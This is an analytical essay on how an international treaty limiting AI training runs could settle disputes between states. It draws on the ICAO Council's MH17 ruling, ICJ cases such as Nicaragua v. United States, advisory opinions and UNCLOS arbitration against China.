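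The If Anyone Builds It annotations present the treaty text as an illustration and say that its drafters are not policymakers or well versed in international law. The annotations also concede that no treaty can stop a state from taking whatever protective action it thinks its security requires.

This makes the veto in the later agreement harder to defend. State A has a reason to hold back while the Council might still rule against B, but it loses that reason once B vetoes the inspection. If both have nuclear weapons, A may well restart its own training rather than attack, and the agreement would collapse without a ruling on the complaint.

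## An aviation council that ruled against Russia

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, also has a council that judges disputes between members. Unlike in the MIRI drafts, a state cannot vote on its own case. In May 2025 the council, made up of government delegates, ruled that Russia, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, had broken international law over the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. Russia has since appealed, which suspended the ruling.

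### Articles 84 to 88 of the Chicago Convention

ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, sets out the procedure in five articles. Every state that joins the treaty accepts them and cannot opt out.

Suppose State B closes its airspace to State A's airlines, and A thinks this breaks the Convention. If negotiation fails, Article 84 lets A take the dispute to the Council without B's agreement. The full membership elects the Council's 36 member states for three years. If A or B has a seat, it may not vote on the case. Under Article 52, a decision needs a majority of the Council's members, which is 19 votes.

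The loser has 60 days from receiving the decision to appeal, either to the ICJ or to an arbitral tribunal that both sides accept. Under Article 85, if a state in the dispute has not accepted the Court's Statute, each side names one arbitrator and the two arbitrators choose an umpire. If one side names nobody within three months, the President of the Council picks an arbitrator for it from a standing list. The President also picks the umpire if the arbitrators can't agree on one within 30 days. Neither side can therefore block the tribunal by refusing to name an arbitrator. Few states would need this route today, since all UN members are parties to the Statute.

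Under Article 86, an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the Court or tribunal rules, and that ruling is final. The exception is a decision on whether an international airline is complying with the Convention, which stays in force during the appeal unless the Council chooses otherwise.

Under Article 87, members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final decision. Under Article 88, the Assembly, where all members sit, must suspend the voting power of a state in default.

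### The complaint over flight MH17

Flight MH17 was on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur when a Buk surface-to-air missile hit it over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands held Russia responsible in May 2018 and opened talks, which Russia later ended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands and Australia submit complaint against Russia* (2022). The two countries then brought a complaint to the Council under Article 3 bis of the Convention, which prohibits the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

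ICAO's *Work Programme of the Organization in the Legal Field* (2025) gives the dates of each step up to the ruling:

| Date | Step | Days since the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 March 2022 | Australia and the Netherlands file the complaint | 0 |
| 28 July 2022 | Russia objects that the Council has no jurisdiction | 136 |
| 17 March 2023 | The Council rejects the objection | 368 |
| 14 November 2023 | Russia files its last written arguments | 610 |
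| 15 March 2024 | The Council decides to examine the case | 732 |
| 7 February 2025 | The Council ends its examination and invites final arguments | 1,061 |
| 12 May 2025 | The Council rules against Russia | 1,155 |

Russia took part for the first two years. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, it withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024, and its foreign ministry announced that Russia recognised neither the Council's authority over the case nor any decision the Council might make. The Council invited Russia back several times and continued the case without it.

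The ruling was the Council's first on the merits of a dispute between members, according to ICAO (2025). The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) calls the majority "large" and the UK Government's *MH17* calls it "clear", but neither gives a count.

Australia and the Netherlands also wanted the Council to order talks on reparation and oversee them, so that Russia would negotiate in good faith and to a timetable. On 21 May the Council ordered the parties to immediately start good-faith negotiations on full reparation. ICAO's summary of the order mentions no deadline or supervision. After three years of proceedings, the two governments had to negotiate again with Russia, which had already abandoned one set of talks.

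### Russia's appeal

The Council issued its final decision on 30 June 2025, and Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September. According to ASIL's summary, Russia's main argument is that the Chicago Convention doesn't apply during armed conflict. Article 89 of the Convention preserves the "freedom of action" of states affected by war. The argument is awkward for Russia, which denied taking part in the fighting in 2014. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?* (Pezzano, 2026) examines whether a state that started a war can rely on the article.

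According to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025), Russia also argues that the Council applied the wrong standard of proof, made basic procedural errors and ordered remedies beyond its powers, and that Russia isn't legally responsible for the missile. The Court gave Russia until 29 June 2026 to file its full written case, and Australia and the Netherlands until 29 January 2027 to reply.

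The case was still at the written stage in late 2026. On 5 November Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said that Russia had challenged the decision on nine grounds and that it was frozen, according to the Russian state news agency Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

Under Article 86, Russia has no duty to carry out the decision while the appeal lasts. Critics of the Council can fairly point out that Russia has paid nothing, but it is not yet defying a final ruling. Its compliance will matter more if the Court upholds the decision, though even then the penalties look weak. Russia has no vote in the Council, so it could lose only its vote in the Assembly. The sanction in Article 87 falls on airlines, many of which Western countries have already banned from their airspace.

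### Why Russia could not block the ruling

The recusal rule took a vote away from Australia, which had a Council seat, but not from Russia. Russia had a seat when the complaint arrived but lost it in the election that autumn, so it could not have voted in May 2025 even without the rule. It failed again to win a seat in 2025 and did not stand in November 2026, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО*.

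That left 35 possible voters. To block the ruling, Russia needed 17 of them to vote no, abstain or stay away. The recusal rule would have mattered much more if Russia had held a permanent seat, as it would under the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. With only Russia and Australia barred from voting, Russia would still have needed 16 other governments not to vote yes.

An earlier case shows the rule applied to accused states. In 2017 Qatar complained that Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had closed their airspace to its planes. All but Bahrain had seats on the Council. In June 2018 the Council rejected the four states' objections to its jurisdiction by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020). Those figures add up to 33, the full Council minus the three accused members.

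How a council counts its majority matters as much as who may vote. If it needed only a majority of the members still allowed to vote, an accuser could disqualify hostile voters by adding them to the complaint. Suppose State A, on a council of 15, accused B and three of B's allies on the council. All five would lose their votes, and six of the remaining ten members could decide the case. ICAO's rule avoids this by requiring a majority of all members, which on this council would be eight votes however many members the complaint disqualified.

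The fixed majority also has a drawback, which may soon affect Russia. In October 2023 Russia used the same procedure to accuse 37 states of illegal aviation sanctions. Six of the ten major aviation states that won seats in 2025 are among the accused, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, according to the election results in CCAA's *Complete election of the members of the ICAO Council* (2025), a notice from Cameroon's aviation authority. Because parties to a dispute cannot vote on it, Russia would need 19 votes from at most 30 members. If 18 members of a 36-seat council were parties to one dispute, neither side could win because only 18 members could vote.

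### Delegates as judges

Council members are governments, and their delegates vote on instructions from home. The same delegates set aviation standards and run the agency, so a government judging another state may soon need that state's support on a different matter. Zakharova calls the Council politically biased and under Western control.

The Council's recent decisions give this complaint some support. It rejected Russia's objection to its jurisdiction in 2023. In March 2025 it rejected Iran's, in a case over the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian missiles shot down in 2020, and accepted Argentina's objection to a complaint by Venezuela. The side friendlier to Washington won all three times. But three cases are very few, and the side with the stronger legal argument may have won each time. The Qatar case is harder to explain by alliances, since the United States had close military ties with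 both sides. The ICJ upheld the Council's decision in that case in 2020.

Courts have also reached similar conclusions about MH17. A Dutch criminal court convicted three men in their absence in 2022, and in July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing. These rulings make it hard to dismiss the Council's finding as a purely political vote, but they are not fully independent because they rest on much of the same evidence. Investigators from Belgium, Malaysia, Ukraine and the two accusers, Australia and the Netherlands, gathered a large part of it.

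Russia objects to the Council's reliance on this work, and an AI council would face the same objection. If State A's satellites and spies supply most of the evidence of a hidden data centre, State B will say that its accuser also ran the investigation. The agency's inspectors would be a better source, as long as State B cannot keep them out.

The main protection against a biased council is an appeal to judges, which works better when the council explains its decision. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, notes that the Council gave no reasons for the earlier decisions that reached the ICJ, though its rules required them. In 2020 the Court told the Council that giving reasons would help the Court in future appeals. The MH17 decision includes reasons, and Foysal expects the Court to re-examine both the law and the facts, for the first time in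 an ICAO appeal. He also thinks the Court should give some weight to the Council's view of the evidence, because otherwise the Council's proceedings would only be preparation for the appeal.

### Three years for a ruling

The Council took 1,155 days to rule on MH17, spending the first 368 deciding whether it had jurisdiction. The MIRI drafts give an accused state five days for its first answer, ideally followed by a ruling within hours or days. If a banned training run takes three days, State B could complete 385 in a row before a council as slow as ICAO's ruled on the first.

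The comparison is a little unfair, because the MH17 case concerned compensation for an event years earlier. ICAO's Council can move faster when it isn't acting as a judge. After Belarus forced down a Ryanair flight in May 2021, the Council met within four days and ordered an investigation, but it did not condemn Belarus until July 2022. Even a rapid fact-finding mission would be too slow for a run that ends the same week.

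Russia's appeal adds to the delay and will have suspended the decision for over 16 months by the January 2027 deadline, before any hearing. An accused state can also appeal earlier, as soon as the Council accepts jurisdiction. Russia did not do so in 2023, but Iran did in its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025), a month after losing on jurisdiction, and ICAO treats that decision as suspended. The similar appeal in the Qatar case took two years. A determined great power could use both appeals to delay a final ruling for most of a decade.

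The exception for airlines in Article 86 is a precedent for keeping an order to stop training in force during an appeal, so that State B could not delay compliance by appealing.

### AI proposals modelled on ICAO

Several researchers use ICAO as a model for AI governance, but they mostly borrow its system of standards and audits. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether each country regulates its AI companies properly. Other states would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries. This resembles aviation, where ICAO audits national regulators and a government can refuse flights from countries with poor oversight. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) also cites ICAO as an example of a body that sets standards. Neither paper bases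 its design on Articles 84 to 88.

The certification plan would need a way to settle disputes, because a country that lost its certificate could lose a large part of its exports. Copying Article 84 would help State B challenge State A's import ban, but not the organisation's decision to withhold the certificate, since Article 84 covers only disagreements between states.

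## Referral to the International Court of Justice

Russia's appeal over flight MH17 moved that dispute from government delegates to the judges of the International Court of Justice. A treaty can also send disputes straight to the court. The wording of the clause determines whether an accused great power can refuse, and existing clauses are of three kinds.

### Three kinds of ICJ clause

The weakest kind of referral clause requires both states to agree each time. Under Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states in a dispute must consult each other, and they may refer the matter to the ICJ "by mutual consent". The convention's Executive Council may offer its good offices, urge the two sides to start a procedure they choose and recommend a time limit. The Conference of the States Parties must also consider questions about a dispute if a member raises them. A state therefore can't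 keep a complaint against it from the other members, but it can refuse to go to court. The nuclear test-ban treaty has almost the same article.

The 1985 convention on the ozone layer has an opt-in clause, so one state can sue another unilaterally only if both have declared that they accept the Court's jurisdiction. The clause also applies to later protocols unless they provide otherwise, so it carried over to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. If states adopted a general AI convention with the same clause and later added a protocol limiting chips, this weak clause would also apply to those limits, the most important rules, unless the protocol provided otherwise.

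The strongest kind of referral clause lets one state take a dispute to the Court without the other's consent. Article XVII of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, appears to do this. According to the English text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette, a dispute that negotiation does not settle "shall be referred" to the ICJ "unless the parties concerned agree on another mode of settlement". Both states must agree to avoid the Court, so if one refuses, the case stays there.

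The article doesn't expressly allow one party to make the referral alone, which leaves a little room for argument. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda in 2002 using an almost identical sentence in the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), and in its 2006 judgment the ICJ accepted that the sentence gives it jurisdiction. Congo still lost on this point because it had not shown that the two countries disagreed about the WHO constitution itself.

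The same restriction applies to Article XVII, which covers only disputes about the IAEA's Statute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, has no dispute clause. An AI treaty that copied Article XVII would have to put its limits on training runs in the same document as the clause, or extend the clause to cover the document that contained them.

### AI drafts that mention the Court

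The first drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention named the ICJ, but only for cases that both sides agreed to bring. Under the final text, one state cannot take another to the Court without the other's further consent. The same is true of Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) and both MIRI drafts, one of which is the agreement by Scher and colleagues.

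The draft *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* (2024) follows the model of human rights treaties. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich published it after a summit with more than 50 experts, intending to start a debate and take the draft to the UN Human Rights Council in 2025. For enforcement, *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (Kriebitz and Corrigan, 2025) emphasises continuous monitoring by a special rapporteur, an independent expert who investigates and reports. The UN's existing rapporteurs can criticise a government without its consent, but they need an invitation to visit the country and cannot issue binding rulings.

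Human rights treaties could serve as precedents for a stronger clause. The 1965 convention against racial discrimination lets one state take another to the ICJ if negotiation and the treaty's own procedures fail. The 1984 convention against torture allows this if the two sides cannot organise an arbitration within six months. States have been able to opt out of both clauses. The UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, also provides for arbitration first and then the ICJ, and lets states opt out. It is probably the best guide to what UN negotiators would accept in an AI treaty.

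Some proposals leave open which body would decide disputes. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a protocol on the most dangerous systems, with an "adjudication mechanism to settle disputes", and would build on existing bodies where possible. The ICJ could serve as this mechanism, though the protocol would still have to specify who could start a case.

Without a clause referring disputes to the Court, a state would have to rely on general international law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have a duty to take precautions against extreme risks from AI, but admits that a tribunal with jurisdiction to test this duty may be hard to find. The paper recommends human rights courts and monitoring bodies instead.

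The Marshall Islands' nuclear disarmament cases show how hard it is to get a dispute heard by the Court. In 2014 the country filed claims against nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing to pursue disarmament. Six of them, including the United States, Russia and China, had not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, so those cases did not proceed. In 2016 the Court dismissed the other three, against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, because the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear to them before suing. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. A state that plans to sue over AI should at least send a formal complaint first.

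### Nicaragua v. United States

On 9 April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and backing the Contras, rebels fighting its left-wing government. The ICJ's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* records that the Court issued an interim order on 10 May, telling the United States to stop restricting access to Nicaraguan ports. The order took 31 days, far less than a full case, but too long to stop an AI training run that lasts three days.

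Nicaragua relied on two kinds of advance consent. The United States had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1946, and a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries had its own ICJ clause. Three days before Nicaragua sued, the American secretary of state, George Shultz, sent the UN a letter excluding disputes with Central American states from the 1946 acceptance, with immediate effect. But the United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance, and the Court held it to that promise.

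Nicaragua's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction was also flawed, because it had signed up to the ICJ's predecessor in 1929 but had apparently never delivered its ratification. The ICJ still upheld its jurisdiction by 15 votes to 1 in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1984). Five of the 16 judges thought it lacked jurisdiction under the general declarations, but only two rejected the friendship treaty as a basis. The treaty's clause was therefore the safer basis, which is a reason to write the Court's jurisdiction into an AI treaty itself rather than rely on general declarations.

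In January 1985 the United States announced that it would no longer take part in the case. It gave notice in May to end the friendship treaty and in October to end its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The case continued, because jurisdiction depends on the consent in force on the day a state files. The Court's Statute also allows it to decide a case when a party is absent, as long as it satisfies itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law.

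The ICJ ruled on 27 June 1986, 809 days after Nicaragua filed. It rejected the American argument of collective self-defence by 12 votes to 3. It found that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua, and that it owed Nicaragua compensation.

The American acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless every affected treaty party was also a party to the case. The Court applied this condition by 11 votes to 4, so it could not base its ruling on the UN Charter. It relied instead on customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, which also prohibits aggression. No customary rule limits AI training runs, so if a state sued under an AI treaty and the respondent's consent included the same condition, the Court might have to dismiss the case.

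The friendship treaty also made an exception for measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The Court decided for itself whether the American measures were necessary, and pointed out that the treaty did not refer to measures that a party "considers" necessary. An AI treaty that included that word could therefore let State B decide whether its own measures were necessary.

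### The veto on enforcement

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each party to a case must comply with the ICJ's decision. If one does not, the other may go to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures to give effect to the judgment but has no duty to act.

Nicaragua went to the UN Security Council in July and again in October 1986, seeking a resolution that called for compliance with the Court's judgment. Both times 11 of the 15 members voted in favour, three abstained and the United States used its veto, although neither draft included sanctions. In November the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding. The US Congress had meanwhile approved 100 million dollars for the Contras.

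Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council decisions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement. But Article 94, which covers the enforcement of judgments, is in Chapter XIV, so the rule does not apply to it. An AI treaty cannot change the Charter, but it could let its own conference suspend a state that defies a ruling and bar that state from the vote.

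Nicaragua never received compensation. It dropped its claim in 1991, after an election brought in a government friendlier to Washington.

The United States failed to stop the case at the first of the four points where a state can do so, because it had consented in advance and could not withdraw in time. It could not keep the tribunal from forming or block the ruling's adoption, because the ICJ is a standing court whose judgments need no vote by governments. It succeeded only at the last point, by refusing to comply and vetoing enforcement.

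### Withdrawing consent after a case

Great powers have repeatedly responded to a case by making sure that nobody could bring another like it.

| Year | State | What had happened | What the state did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | France | Australia and New Zealand sued over nuclear tests in the Pacific | Ended its general acceptance of the ICJ |
| 1985 | United States | Nicaragua sued over the Contras | Gave notice to end its general acceptance |
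| 2005 | United States | Mexico won a case about prisoners on death row | Left the ICJ protocol on consular relations |
| 2017 | United Kingdom | The Marshall Islands sued over nuclear disarmament | Excluded most such disputes from its general acceptance |
| 2018 | United States | Palestine sued over the American embassy in Jerusalem | Left the ICJ protocol on diplomatic relations |

The protocols that the United States left in 2005 and 2018 are short optional treaties, separate from the main conventions on consuls and diplomats. Each lets one party sue another at the ICJ. The United States had used both in 1979, when it sued Iran over the hostages in the US embassy in Tehran. Because the protocols were separate, it could later leave them and keep every other benefit of the conventions. The United Kingdom's situation was a little different, because it had won its case.

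Drafters of an AI treaty could prevent this by putting the ICJ clause in the main text, prohibiting reservations to it and requiring long notice to withdraw. State B would then have to leave the whole treaty to escape the Court, and would lose its right to inspect A's data centres. The United States has shown that it will sometimes give up a whole treaty for this reason. In October 2018, on the day it announced its departure from the diplomatic protocol, it also said it would end its 1955 friendship treaty with Iran, which Iran was using to challenge American sanctions.

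### Reservations by China, Russia and others

The People's Republic of China has not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, and when it joins a treaty with an ICJ clause, it typically enters a reservation stating that it is not bound by that clause. It has done this for the conventions on genocide, racial discrimination, discrimination against women, and torture.

The Soviet Union also rejected the ICJ clauses in six human rights treaties until 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government withdrew its reservations to them. Russia inherited that consent, and Georgia relied on it to sue Russia in 2008, as did Ukraine in 2017 and 2022. In March 2022, the Court ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ignored the order. Few great powers still accept ICJ clauses, presumably because a government can regret accepting one decades later.

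A state's reservation to a treaty's ICJ clause can end a case against it almost at once. The United States has such a reservation to the Genocide Convention, and in 1999 the Court relied on it to dismiss Yugoslavia's genocide claim over the NATO bombing. The United Arab Emirates has a similar reservation, and in May 2025 the Court removed Sudan's genocide case against it from the list, two months after Sudan had filed.

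### When states comply

States have obeyed some unwelcome judgments. In 1994 the ICJ awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a desert territory that Libya had occupied for about two decades, and Libya withdrew its troops within four months. In 2002 the Court awarded the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, and Nigeria withdrew its soldiers in 2006. Cameroon had brought that case alone, and Nigeria complied even though it had contested the Court's jurisdiction.

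The United States has also complied with a judgment of the Court. In October 1984, while Washington was contesting Nicaragua's case, a chamber of the Court drew the maritime boundary between the United States and Canada in the Gulf of Maine, and both countries accepted it. They had agreed to bring the case together, and each wanted a settled boundary more than any particular stretch of sea.

Mexico's death row case had a mixed result. The Court ruled in 2004 that American officials had failed to inform 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and called for a review of their convictions and sentences. Oklahoma's governor commuted one death sentence within weeks. President George W. Bush told state courts to carry out the judgment, but the Supreme Court held in 2008 that he could not compel them without an act of Congress. Texas executed one of the 51, José Medellín,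 that August.

The good overall record is therefore weaker evidence about AI disputes than it may seem. Many cases concern borders, which both sides need to settle, and states often choose the Court for disputes they could lose without serious harm. A ruling that ordered a great power to stop its most advanced AI project would be more like the Nicaragua case. Such a ruling could still help, because allies might be less willing to supply chips to a government that the Court had found in breach, and officials inside that government who wanted to comply would have a stronger argument.

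### Complaints against an AI agency

Only states can be parties to a case before the ICJ. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists three treaty-style proposals, by PauseAI (a campaign group), Tolga Bilge, and Miotti and Wasil. Each would create a new international agency or commission. If the agency's inspectors leaked a state's chip designs to a competitor, that state could not sue the agency at the ICJ, however strong the treaty's referral clause. International agencies also normally have immunity from national courts.

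The usual substitute is an advisory opinion. Under Article XVII of the IAEA's Statute, the agency's General Conference and its Board of Governors can each ask the ICJ a legal question, if the UN General Assembly has authorised them to. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. For an AI agency, the procedure would work like this:

1. B asks the agency's council or conference to put a question to the Court, such as whether inspectors may copy chip designs.
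2. The council or conference votes on whether to ask.
3. The Court checks that the question is a legal one within the scope of the agency's work.
4. Governments and the agency submit their views, and the Court gives its opinion.

B is most likely to fail at the vote, because the body B accuses decides whether the question goes to the Court. On MIRI's two-member council, which works by consensus, either the United States or China could probably block the request. It would be safer to let a small minority of members make the request, or to require the agency to forward any member's question. The UN General Assembly can also make the request, and no state has a veto there, but B would have to persuade a majority of the world's governments that its complaint mattered.

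The Court enforces the limit on scope. In 1996 it refused to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. It reasoned that the WHO deals with the weapons' health effects, which do not depend on whether their use is legal. On the same day, the Court answered a similar question from the General Assembly. An agency founded outside the UN system, as MIRI's coalition might be, could not ask the Court for an opinion until the General Assembly had authorised it.

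Advisory opinions are also slow. The General Assembly waited almost 28 months, from March 2023 to July 2025, for an opinion on states' duties on climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, but a great power may eventually act on one. In 2019 the Court advised that the United Kingdom should end its administration of the Chagos Islands, which it had separated from Mauritius before Mauritian independence. The British government first dismissed the opinion, then signed a treaty in May 2025 to hand over sovereignty. Mauritius could not have won this in an ordinary case, because the United Kingdom had excluded disputes with Commonwealth countries from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

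### Opinions that a treaty makes binding

A treaty can require both sides to accept an advisory opinion as decisive. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities does this for disputes between the UN and a member state. The IAEA has a similar agreement, printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975). If the agency and a member disagree about what the agreement means and don't choose another way to settle the dispute, "a request shall be made" for an advisory opinion.

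The UN used its procedure against Malaysia in 1998. Companies there had sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN special rapporteur, for defamation over remarks in a magazine interview. The UN claimed he had immunity, but Malaysian courts let the suits go ahead. In 1999 the ICJ advised by 14 votes to 1 that he was immune, and a Malaysian court accepted this the following year.

That case protected a UN expert from a state, while B would need protection from the agency. The existing agreements cover only privileges and immunities, so they would not cover a complaint that the agency had misread the limit on training runs. An AI treaty could extend the method to all disputes between the agency and its members. But states can enter reservations to such clauses, as several have done with the UN's, and the agency might phrase the question in its own favor. Malaysia complained about this in 1998. The treaty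 could let each side submit its own question.

### Suing a member state instead

B might instead sue one of the governments behind the agency's decision. Yugoslavia tried this in 1999 to stop the NATO bombing. It could not sue NATO itself, so it filed separate cases against ten NATO members. The Court threw out the cases against the United States and Spain within weeks because neither had consented to its jurisdiction. In 2004 it dismissed the other eight on the ground that Yugoslavia had not been a party to the Court's Statute when it sued. The Court never decided whether a member state is responsible for what the alliance does.

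A state is generally not responsible for the decisions of an international organisation it belongs to, because the organisation is legally separate from its members. The Court also refuses to decide a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that is not a party to the case. State B would therefore struggle to sue State A over a decision that 15 governments had made together.

B would have a better chance if it complained only about A's own conduct. In a 1995 agreement, Greece promised not to object to Macedonia joining international organisations under a provisional name. Macedonia sued in 2008 after Greece opposed its invitation to join NATO. Greece argued that the decision belonged to NATO, which was not before the Court. The Court held that it could judge Greece's objection separately from NATO's decision, and in 2011 it ruled against Greece by 15 votes to 1. Macedonia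 got only a declaration that Greece had broken the agreement, and did not join NATO until 2020, after agreeing to change its name.

An AI treaty could likewise give members grounds to sue one another by imposing duties on each of them, such as not knowingly supporting a false accusation or using what inspectors learn for commercial gain. If state A's delegate passed state B's chip designs to an American or Chinese company, B could sue A for breaching the second duty, provided the treaty also let B go to the Court unilaterally.

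## Arbitration and special tribunals

An AI treaty can also provide its own judges, either in a permanent tribunal or through arbitration. Several AI proposals suggest one or the other but give hardly any detail on who would appoint the judges. The law of the sea has a detailed appointment rule, and claimants have used it to form tribunals for cases against China and Russia when those countries refused to take part.

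### Tribunals in AI proposals

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is a set of policy proposals rather than a draft treaty. Its first phase would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It proposes an international AI tribunal in the next phase, which would create institutions to stop rivalry between states from undoing those controls. The plan's summary gives the purpose of these institutions but doesn't mention judges, claimants or penalties.

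The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* also contains no treaty text, but it goes further by proposing a safety protocol with an Adjudicator to hear disputes between member states. The Adjudicator could also take cases from countries whose own law is inadequate, for instance because it lacks rules on liability for harm from AI. But it would only "recommend action (e.g., remedies, penalties)" to a political Council, which would decide on enforcement.

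The paper gives no rule for appointing the Adjudicator's members or for voting in the Council. If the Council worked by positive consensus and State B had a seat, B could lose its case and then block the penalty. The Council would also adopt some of the law the Adjudicator applies, so B could press the Council to change a rule before the next case.

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) would leave companies mainly to national or EU courts. A case would reach the international level only if a state seemed to be breaking the convention or failing to enforce it. Specialised courts could hear such cases, or a new AI agency could have its own adjudication body, which could also settle disputes between members. This would let one state complain that another had failed to supervise a company, without having to show that the other state's government ordered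 the training run. The paper does not specify who would choose the adjudicators.

In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University proposes a world AI organisation that could make binding decisions on civilian AI. Huang expects it to have "mechanisms for dispute resolution" but doesn't describe them.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the "binding arbitration" of the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a lesson for AI. That description is out of date. Since December 2019, a government that loses a WTO case has been able to stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the appeal. Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead.

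*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2025) takes the WTO as one of four models, but warns that organisations with enforcement powers often become politicised and inefficient. The proposed organisation has no tribunal. It would license APIs (the connections through which customers use a company's model over the internet) and could cut off a violator's access. States could veto the basic standards but not technical enforcement, so a state could not block a penalty against its own company. Those affected could appeal, though Bayer doesn't say which body would hear them. Cutting off API access would do little to a government that ran its own model in its own data centre, and Bayer accepts that closed systems are a weakness of the plan.

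*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, covers proposals made since 2023. It examines five processes that an agreement would need, including auditing and verification, but does not examine dispute settlement. The treaty it recommends would also need dispute settlement, because it relies on national AI safety institutes to decide whether a model is too dangerous to develop further. If one country's institute failed a model and another's passed it, the two governments would have nobody to decide between them.

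The gap is partly due to a division of labour. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, lists resolving disputes among the tasks of an agreement's institutions, but covers only the technology for verification and enforcement.

### Filling the empty seats

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, offers states a choice of the ICJ, a standing tribunal in Hamburg and two kinds of arbitration. If the two sides have made different choices, or one has made none, the dispute goes to arbitration under Annex VII of the convention unless they agree otherwise. Under the ozone convention, the same mismatch leads only to conciliation, whose result either side can disregard.

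An Annex VII tribunal has five members. Each side names one, and they agree on the other three, including the tribunal's president. If a seat stays empty, the claimant can ask the President of the Hamburg tribunal to fill it, normally from a list of people nominated by member states. If that President comes from one of the disputing states, the next most senior judge from neither state makes the appointment.

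The Philippines used every one of these steps against China:

| Step | Time limit under Annex VII | Philippines v. China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claimant starts the case and names one arbitrator | None | 22 January 2013 |
| The respondent names one | 30 days from the notice | China names nobody |
| The Hamburg President fills the respondent's seat | 30 days from the claimant's request | 23 March 2013 |
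| The two sides agree on the other three | 60 days from the notice | No agreement |
| The Hamburg President fills those seats | 30 days from the claimant's request | 24 April 2013 |

The claimant has two weeks to make each request, so the tribunal should be complete within 104 days even if the respondent does nothing. In the Philippines' case, all five arbitrators were in place after 92 days. The tribunal's president then stepped down because his wife was Filipino, and he was replaced in June through the same procedure.

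China refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration, and so gave up its right to appoint one arbitrator and its say in choosing three others. Shunji Yanai, the Japanese judge who was then President of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, therefore chose four of the five. China has cited this as evidence of bias, because it has a dispute with Japan over islands. The rule disqualifies a President from choosing arbitrators only if he or she is a national of a state in the case. That may be too narrow for a dispute between the United States and China, where many possible appointing authorities come from an ally of one side.

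A treaty can instead let a tribunal hear a case with some seats empty. Since 2023 a court of arbitration under the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty has heard Pakistan's complaint about Indian dams without the two members India was entitled to name. India suspended the treaty in April 2025, and two months later the court ruled that the suspension did not end its jurisdiction. India rejects the court's rulings.

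### Philippines v. China

The Philippines sued after China took control in 2012 of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground off the main Philippine island. China returned the notice and never appeared, but the case could continue without it, as at the ICJ. The arbitrators treated a position paper that China published in December 2014 as its objection to their jurisdiction.

China's best argument was that it had not consented to arbitrate the dispute. The convention lets states opt out of arbitration on certain subjects, and in 2006 China had excluded disputes over sea boundaries, historic title and military activities. The tribunal found that most of the case fell outside these exclusions. For instance, China had described its construction of artificial islands as civilian, so the military exclusion did not cover it. But it did bar a claim about a standoff between Chinese ships and Philippine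 marines at Second Thomas Shoal.

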